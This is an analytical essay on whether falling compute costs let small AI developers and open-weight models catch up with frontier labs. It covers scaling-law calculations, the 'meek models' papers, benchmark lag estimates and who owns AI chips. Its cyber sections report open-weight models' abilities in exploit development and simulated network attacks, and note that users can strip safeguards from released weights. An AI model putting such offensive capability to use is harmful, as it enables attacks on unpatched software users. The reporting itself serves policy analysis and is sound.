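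At the frontier, proprietary methods seem to matter much less than money. Training compute rose nearly 5,000x between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to scale. For less capable models, methods matter more. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and proprietary advances contributed about equally. So perhaps half of that gain in access went to particular companies rather than to everyone. The data barely cover models that reason at length, and nobody has repeated the analysis for those.

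### The meek-models argument

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that cheaply trained models will come close to the best ones, even if the leader increases its spending exponentially and everybody else's budget never grows. This would happen despite the leader's apparent advantage from rising budgets and secret methods.

The argument starts from loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as training compute C rises, and Gundlach and colleagues use this estimate of the relationship:

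Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP and, by the paper's estimate, was enough for a leading model in 2017. For both, price-performance improves 1.4x a year and methods improve 2.8x. The small developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader raises its spending about 3.6x a year. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows 3.9x a year for the small developer and 14x for the leader.

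The gap in loss grows at first, because the leader pulls ahead while there is still plenty of loss to remove. It peaks when the leader's loss stops falling faster than the small developer's:

Years to the peak = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3

At that point the gap is about 0.20. By the tenth year the leader spends about $340 million on a model and the small developer still spends $1,000, yet the formula gives a loss of 1.71 for the leader and 1.80 for the small developer. The gap narrows because the leader's loss has nearly reached its floor while the small developer's is still falling. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

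Gundlach and colleagues make a second argument, about running models instead of training them. They assume that a user paying a fixed price per token can run a model whose effective size grows 9x a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall. The training compute that suits a model grows with the square of its size, so the compute behind this user's model grows much faster than any leader's can, until the user is running the best model available. They count every fall in price as a technical gain, which is probably too generous. The argument also holds only if somebody trains the best model and sells it, or a smaller copy of it, at close to cost.

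Gundlach and colleagues report mixed evidence. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive.

### The same race on a simpler curve

The difference between two actors' error rates can shrink while the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose error = k × compute^(−0.1), where k is a constant and the error has no floor. If one actor always has 100 times as much compute as another, its error is always lower by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.58. When the smaller actor's error is 10%, the larger actor's is 6.3%, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the errors are 5.0% and 3.2%, a difference of 1.8 points.

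In the next case, the leader and the small developer start equal, with errors set to 100. The leader's compute grows 4.2x a year, the recent trend for leading models. The small developer's compute grows 1.41x a year, and that growth comes only from faster chips.

| Year | Small developer's error | Leader's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 1.7 |
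| 13 | 64.0 | 15.5 | 48.5 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 35.7 | 1.3 | 34.3 | 26 |
| 50 | 17.9 | 0.1 | 17.9 | 235 |

The difference widens for about 13 years and then shrinks slowly, falling to half its peak by about year 41. The later rows are arithmetic rather than a forecast, because by year 13 the leader has about 1.5 million times as much compute as the small developer. If both began with training runs costing $1 million, the leader's would by then cost roughly $1.5 trillion, so the leader would probably run out of money long before the difference closed.

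Shared methods reduce the difference between the two developers far more than faster chips do. If both also benefit from methods that improve 3x a year, the difference peaks at 20 after about five years, instead of at 48.5 after 13. The meek-models argument therefore depends mainly on small developers getting the leader's methods. If the leader can keep its best methods secret, cheaper chips alone would take decades to bring the others close.

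### Do small differences in error matter?

The difference in error eventually shrinks in both calculations, while the ratio of the errors stays constant or grows. Whether the difference or the ratio matters depends on how errors affect the work done.

The $1,000 model is 0.09 behind the leader in loss, a gap that could clearly hide a very large difference in ability. If we credit GPT-4's training compute with six years of better methods, the loss formula puts its loss at about 1.75. The leader in year ten, which corresponds to 2027, has a loss of 1.71. The whole difference between GPT-4 and the best model of 2027 would then be less than 0.04. This comparison is loose, because part of the recent progress comes from kinds of training that next-token prediction doesn't measure.

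Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. A research brief on the paper, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), concludes that users will find it increasingly difficult to tell cheap models from leading ones. That is the right direction, but the text needed rises only from 13 tokens when the gap peaks to 30 in year ten. Real readers would need more, though 30 tokens is about two sentences.

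Errors also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a system must get every step of a many-step task right, and mistakes are independent of one another. The table compares two systems whose error rates differ by the factor of 1.58 in every row, as they do when one actor has 100 times the other's compute. The systems in each row use about a thousand times as much compute as those in the row above.

| Error per step (follower, leader) | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
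|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.63% | 37%, 53% | 69 steps, 110 steps |
| 0.5%, 0.32% | 61%, 73% | 138 steps, 219 steps |
| 0.25%, 0.16% | 78%, 85% | 277 steps, 439 steps |

The leader's advantage on the 100-step task shrinks from 16 percentage points to 7, but its advantage in the length of task it can manage grows from 41 steps to 162. The systems are the same in both columns. Somebody who needs 100-step tasks done will care less and less about the difference, while somebody with ever longer tasks will care more.

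*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point. It is the most direct reply to the meek-models argument, and it comes from the same three researchers and two colleagues. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer eventually goes to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with a maximum is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. Under some smoothness conditions, a measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Hardly anything grows that slowly. Between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ FLOP, the double logarithm rises by only about 11%.

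This result is a reason for caution about benchmarks, most of which have a maximum score. Scores on such tests would eventually converge in any case, so a narrowing gap is weak evidence that the underlying abilities are converging. Two good measures can also give different results, as in chess. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a bigger computer. But engines with more compute can still beat weaker engines, so a bigger computer still helps someone competing against other engines.

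Fogelson and colleagues also simulate the race using the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Under their assumptions, the small developer starts level with the leader at GPT-4 in March 2023, then follows the same path at about 55% of the leader's speed. Their published constants imply that the leader's advantage would peak at about 34 percentage points on one-hour tasks in late 2026, and at about 47 points on four-hour tasks around the start of 2028. The advantage on each would then shrink, but the difference in time horizon would keep growing. They describe the results as stylised, and the simulation assumes that time horizons double every seven months, while recent models have improved faster.

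The 55% also means that the small developer falls further behind the leader in time. After ten years it reaches the level that the leader reached after five and a half, a lag of four and a half years. After twenty years the lag is nine years. Even so, its scores on any fixed test converge with the leader's.

Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Falling costs therefore eventually give many developers much the same dangerous ability, however far ahead the leader is. Other harms have no such limit, such as those that grow with the number of targets an attacker can hit at once. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could meanwhile use their better models for defence, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work everywhere, particularly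 in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

### Methods that need scale

All of these calculations assume that a better method helps a $1,000 project as much as a $100 million one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent methods, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. The paper measures both by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

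Sanderson and colleagues' main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It processes all the tokens of a training text at once. This makes good use of large numbers of chips but adds overhead that small projects may not make up for. In small-scale experiments, they found that compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on somewhat larger ones.

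An earlier study estimated that language-model methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x each, and all of them together by less than 10x. Even after including improvements described in other studies, they could explain a gain of less than 100x at small scale.

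Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate an advantage of about 77x at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. The switch to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and training data, accounts for 88% of the gain they can explain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a log scale. These estimates rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters. Sanderson and colleagues agree that the advantage grows with compute, but they cite work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues found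 the transformer already ahead.

This weakens the meek-models argument but doesn't overturn it, because the gap in loss still closes eventually. A gain of 100x over eleven years is about 1.5x a year, below the 2.8x that the argument assumes for everyone. If the small developer's methods improve only 1.5x a year, the gap peaks at 0.37 after 4.3 years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3 years. In year ten it is 0.25 instead of 0.09. Cheaper chips also give a small developer more compute each year, so it reaches the scale at which a method like the transformer becomes worthwhile, but only some years after the leader did.

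### Does cheaper computing raise total spending?

A buyer can respond to cheaper computing by spending less or by using more. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using in more places. The same could happen with AI. If the price of compute halves and buyers use 1.4 times as much, their spending falls by 30%. If they use twice as much, spending stays the same, and if they use four times as much, it doubles.

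Leading developers have not simply kept the savings from cheaper computing, since spending on their largest training runs has grown 3.5x a year while compute per dollar has grown 1.43x a year. Spending also rose because developers learned that larger models were better and investors came to expect large revenues from them. If price alone explained the trend, a 1% fall in price would have to raise the use of compute by about 4.5%, which is hard to believe. It is unknown how much of the growth cheaper computing caused.

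A rebound in spending favours large buyers only if they increase their spending by a larger proportion than small buyers do. A large developer can raise billions from investors when computing becomes more useful, whereas a university laboratory with a fixed grant can only benefit from the performance effect within its budget. If large buyers' extra demand also outruns the supply of chips, sellers have less reason to cut prices, and small buyers lose part of the access effect.

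Fogelson and colleagues point out that the leaders' spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. The spending can pay for itself where longer tasks or better results keep earning more. But where customers only need work of a fixed standard, a developer that outspends its rivals gains only a temporary advantage and has little reason to keep outspending them. If revenue fell behind, the leaders would have to slow their spending growth, and small developers would begin to catch up in compute as well as in error.

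## How long leading performance takes to reach ordinary hardware

Supercomputers provide the longest record of how long top speeds take to become ordinary. Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results, by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. In June 1997 the leader was ASCI Red, a US government machine that ran at just over one teraflop (10¹² FLOP per second). By June 2005, eight years later, every machine on the list was at least that fast. Roadrunner reached one petaflop, a thousand times as much, in June 2008, and the 500th machine reached that speed eleven years later. In November 2024 the 500th machine ran at 2.3 petaflops, a speed that China's Tianhe-1A had passed fourteen years earlier.

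The lag has lengthened partly because speeds now grow more slowly and partly because the gap between the fastest machines and the rest has widened. The top machine on the TOP500 list was about 140 times as fast as the one at rank 500 in June 1993 and about 750 times as fast in November 2024. These ratios understate the gap between leading and ordinary hardware, since a machine at rank 500 still costs far more than most laboratories can spend, and many companies with large AI clusters don't submit them to the list.

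The rules of the test fix the amount of arithmetic, so a better method can't make up for a slow machine. Top speed therefore takes roughly eight to fourteen years to spread through better chips and higher spending alone. AI models spread in months, and most of the difference comes from the models themselves.

### Arriving everywhere, used unequally

Economists have measured similar lags between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

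In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) distinguish when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there eventually use it. A country that gets a technology late can still catch up, but one that uses it less intensively can't, because its use levels off lower. Over two centuries, the arrival lags of poor and rich countries converged, but their intensity of use diverged. Comin and Mestieri attribute the growing income gap of the twentieth century mainly to that divergence in use.

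Arrival and heavy use can move in opposite directions because a technology arrives with its first unit, whereas heavy use requires somebody to pay for every further one. A country has the telephone once its capital has an exchange, but running a line to every village takes income, wires and electricity. Similarly, a student with one graphics card and a company with 100,000 data-centre chips may both be able to run last year's best model, but the company can run it on at least 100,000 problems at once. Nearly all the lags in the rest of this section are lags in arrival.

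### A year-old frontier on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models overall. It fitted one trend line to the top scores of small open-weight models and another to the top scores of frontier models, then averaged the distance between the lines in months.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
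| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The agreement among the first three is less reassuring than it looks, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. LM Arena is the only one that depends on users' preferences, and it shows a much longer lag. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for the frontier. At those rates, the gap of about 80 points in August 2025 would close in under two years. I would give that projection little weight, partly because voters choosing between two short answers may stop noticing differences that matter on longer work.

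A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run, because the whole model has to fit. Epoch AI assumes that users compress each parameter to about 4 bits, or 0.54 bytes with overhead. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time, has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 in the slightly larger units that software reports. The cached text of an 8,000-token conversation takes 6.6 of these units and other software takes 2, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. But models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The cache then grows to 15 units, and by the same arithmetic only about 25 billion parameters would fit. Users can shrink the cache or move part of the model to the computer's main memory, but this usually reduces speed or quality.

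Newer models allow a rough update. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from April 2026, a score of 145.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is just above the frontier of March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6) and below that of April 2025 (OpenAI's o3, at 147.1), so the lag is about twelve months. Given the uncertainty in Qwen's score, it could be from about ten months to more than fifteen. In August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which also fits on a gaming card, matched a frontier model from eleven months earlier. The lag on this index has hardly changed, but the gap in scores with the current frontier grew from about 11 points to 13.5 because the frontier moved faster in the later period.

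### What better cards contribute

The RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and can hold models of up to about 28 billion parameters. Comparing the best models that fit on each card gives an idea of how much the newer card's extra memory improved performance. The scores below come from the data behind Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate, and the last column is calculated from them.

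| Benchmark | Best small model in 2023 | Best by August 2025, up to 28 billion parameters | Best by August 2025, up to 40 billion | Share of the gain due to the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 18% | 68.9% | 74% | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25% | 77% | 82% | 9% |
| LM Arena | 1,145 | 1,363 | 1,382 | 8% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2 | 49 | 53 | 8% |

Somebody who kept the older card would still have received more than nine-tenths of the improvement. The extra memory gave home users the equivalent of two or three months of progress at the frontier's average pace over those two years. Without it, they would have been perhaps nine to fifteen months behind the frontier instead of six to twelve.

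Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2 27B, though OpenAI has never confirmed a number. The RTX 4090 was the top gaming card throughout that year, so running a GPT-4-level model at home became possible entirely because of better small models.

The 8% to 9% figure is rough because each entry in the table depends on a single model and developers had had only half a year to design for the larger card. It also covers only memory. A faster card produces answers sooner, but test scores don't measure speed. More importantly, better chips helped home users mostly through other people's data centres, because chips there helped to train the small models and many small models learned from the answers of large ones.

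### Open-weight models of any size

Most open-weight models are too large for a gaming graphics card, but a university or company can run them on a few rented servers. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

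The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier advances 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

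The earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and about 7 points. The lag seems to have grown a little, though other measures give different lags for the earlier period. For example, SemiAnalysis considers DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of statistics. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Several groups compared it with earlier closed models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

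| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | GPT-5 Pro | 8 months |

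The last row applies the stricter definition to Epoch AI's scores. Estimates of how far behind a single model was on a single day therefore range from three to eight months.

### Cyber tasks

AISI's results are particularly useful because they cover both short and long tasks. The short tasks are 70 exercises in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, was five months behind. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

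For the long tasks, AISI builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can get through an attack on its own. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was released seven months before it and was not at the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Still, if small differences in error accumulate over many steps, the lag should be longer on longer tasks.

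AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. A joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests that open-weight models had not caught up by the summer. It measured how well Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, could develop exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. By contrast, Epoch AI scores Kimi K3 only 5 points below the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with a model from about five months earlier.

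The autumn figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a model seven months behind can be much less accurate.

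### Tuning to the test

Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily on the kinds of question that appear in public benchmarks. Epoch AI says these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. It gives the same warning about small models on gaming cards. The furniture test helps to check this because few developers can have prepared for it, and its lag is seven months, compared with four on the general index.

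The lag is also counted from too late a date if a leading developer uses a model internally before selling it, or never sells it. Comparing public releases would then make a rival seem closer than it is. A smaller bias makes the lag seem longer than it is, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested.

This evidence suggests that the best open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the leading models on most tests, and that models that can run on a gaming graphics card are about a year behind. The shorter estimates come mostly from public benchmarks.

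### Somebody has to train the model

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B fits easily on a gaming card, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 5090 gaming card peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. If it averaged 40% of that, it would need more than 600 years to train the model, even if training fitted in its memory. People who own such cards can therefore adapt finished models at home, but they rely on others to train the successors.

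The short lags therefore depend on a few organisations with large clusters continuing to publish their models, which they could stop doing. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but has not published the weights of some of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. If all such releases ended, everybody who relies on them would fall another month behind every month, however much their graphics cards improved.

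Funding is one reason to expect fewer releases of open models. A company that gives its model away has to pay for the next training run another way, and those runs keep getting more expensive. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) ties the gap between open and closed models to how developers fund the open ones, and predicts that open models won't keep up in every area.

Open-weight developers also depend on the leaders. Many of them use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Epoch AI names this as one reason small models have caught up so quickly. If a leader stopped selling access to its best model, distillation would become much harder, and the lag could grow even if chips stayed the same.

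Once a developer publishes a model, though, nobody can take it back. AISI notes that users can remove its safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. Epoch AI reports that by late October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. An attacker may not care that a closed model could have done this half a year earlier.

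### Cheap to rent, expensive to leave idle

The price of a given level of performance has been falling several-fold a year. Comparisons from AISI's tests cover only tasks easy enough for both models to solve every time, with costs calculated from advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The savings of 2.5x and 45x are too different to result from technical progress alone, so they must partly reflect how much profit each seller wants.

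Owning the hardware is cheap per token only for people who use it heavily. A 40-billion-parameter model takes up about 22 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes a second, so if the model uses all its parameters for every token, one user gets at most about 80 tokens a second. At that speed, a $2,500 card that lasts three years and runs for an hour a day costs about $8 per million tokens, before electricity. If it ran day and night, the cost would fall to about 33 cents. A data centre gets closer to the second figure because it has customers at all hours, and it can also serve many of them at once on the same chip. Large owners therefore have a cost advantage even when everybody has the same model.

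### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce just as it became the main limit on running models at home. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and graphics cards. They also make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and Micron has said that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. When data centres buy more high-bandwidth memory, the factories have less capacity left for other memory.

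In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand after February 2026, to better supply its "larger, strategic customers". In January the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55% to 60% in one quarter. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, raised prices most on the boards with the most memory. Its 16-gigabyte board went from $120 to $205 in two steps between December and February, while the 1-gigabyte version stayed at $45.

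Someone who wants to run AI models but can afford only a 24-gigabyte card instead of a 32-gigabyte one loses about two or three months of progress, going by the earlier comparison of the two cards. That is a modest setback because small models improve so quickly. A buyer who can no longer afford any suitable card has to rent.

Renting may not stay cheap either. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3x to 4x a year while demand grows about 10x, though they admit the two are hard to compare. If the estimate is even roughly right, sellers will have little reason to pass on their savings, and buyers with long-term contracts will be better protected than those who pay by the month.

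The lag for gaming cards would not reflect any of this, because it depends on the best model that fits on an RTX 5090, not on how many people can afford the card.

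## Which companies own, rent and use AI chips

Buyers who can't afford enough chips can rent them, and some of the richest AI developers also rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, that also build their own AI models. A customer normally decides what its rented chips run, but only until the contract ends.

### Who owns the chips

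Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI note gives lower figures, about two-thirds and about 60%, so their share is uncertain by several percentage points. Both sets of figures show a rise of 7 or 8 points in under two years.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's stock a year earlier at 1.36 million, so it grew about 3.7x during 2025 while the world's stock tripled. That would have raised Google's share from about 20% to 25%, accounting for much of the hyperscalers' combined gain. Most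 of Google's growth came from chips that other companies could rent from it but could rarely buy.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, owned about 4%, and Elon Musk's xAI about 3%. That leaves roughly 17%, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, for everybody else, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, the carmaker Tesla and every university.

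These figures are estimates because the big owners don't publish full lists of their chips. Epoch AI starts with the chipmakers' revenue and uses reported prices to work out how many chips of each model they sold. It then divides the chips among the buyers. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, the best evidence is the information it gives investors about its largest customers, who usually bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

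Analysts' estimates help show how that half is divided among companies. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI compares such figures with each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. It also accounts for hyperscalers' discounts of 5% to 10%, which give them 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

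The estimate for CoreWeave is easier to check, because the company publishes its power capacity. Epoch AI's count of CoreWeave's chips implies rental revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers' accounts mix AI chips with warehouses and ordinary servers, so they don't allow such a direct check.

The count also treats a chip as owned once its maker books the sale, even if the chip is still in a half-built server or waiting for power. It leaves out the stock that Nvidia had yet to deliver, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI also uses "own" loosely. For example, its estimates credit all of xAI's second large data centre to xAI, although outside investors hold part of it.

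Counting every TPU as Google's worked for 2025 but won't work for much longer. Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is 40% of all the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, and some of the new chips are for Anthropic.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX has taken over.

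| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Where the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mainly Meta |
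| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly its own data centres |

The middle estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million chips. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total is 20 million and the labs used about 31% of it. But the 20 million includes chips that had been sold and were not yet running, while the labs' figures include only chips in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, which raises the labs' share to 38%.

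If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but the longer delay would also leave Google's and Meta's labs with fewer working chips, which lowers the share to about 47%. The five labs therefore probably used between a third and a half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller model developers, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

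OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data-centre capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converted that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling, and got 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got a similar result, 1.64 million.

The main evidence of Anthropic's capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. OpenAI's estimate may also be wrong.

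Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents. About 69% of them were running, and DeepMind used about 46% of those, or an estimated 1.58 million. The 46% is largely guesswork. Epoch AI thinks anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible, so OpenAI's apparent lead over DeepMind could easily be an error. Meta's split between its AI lab and its recommendation systems is about as uncertain.

The number of AI chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many its own AI lab uses. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but its lab probably had fewer to use than OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft own even more than Meta, and their own labs appear to be well behind those in the table. Concentrated ownership has so far not stopped companies that own almost no chips from building some of the leading models.

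It also isn't always clear who counts as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI can't redirect to research, so Epoch AI doesn't count them as OpenAI's. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's, and they make up about a tenth of its compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers, so it can't show how far behind Chinese labs or smaller companies are.

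### Growing faster than the supply

OpenAI's compute grew about 17x in the two years to the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew 5.7x in 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million. A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while its share of that supply rises, so this can't continue indefinitely.

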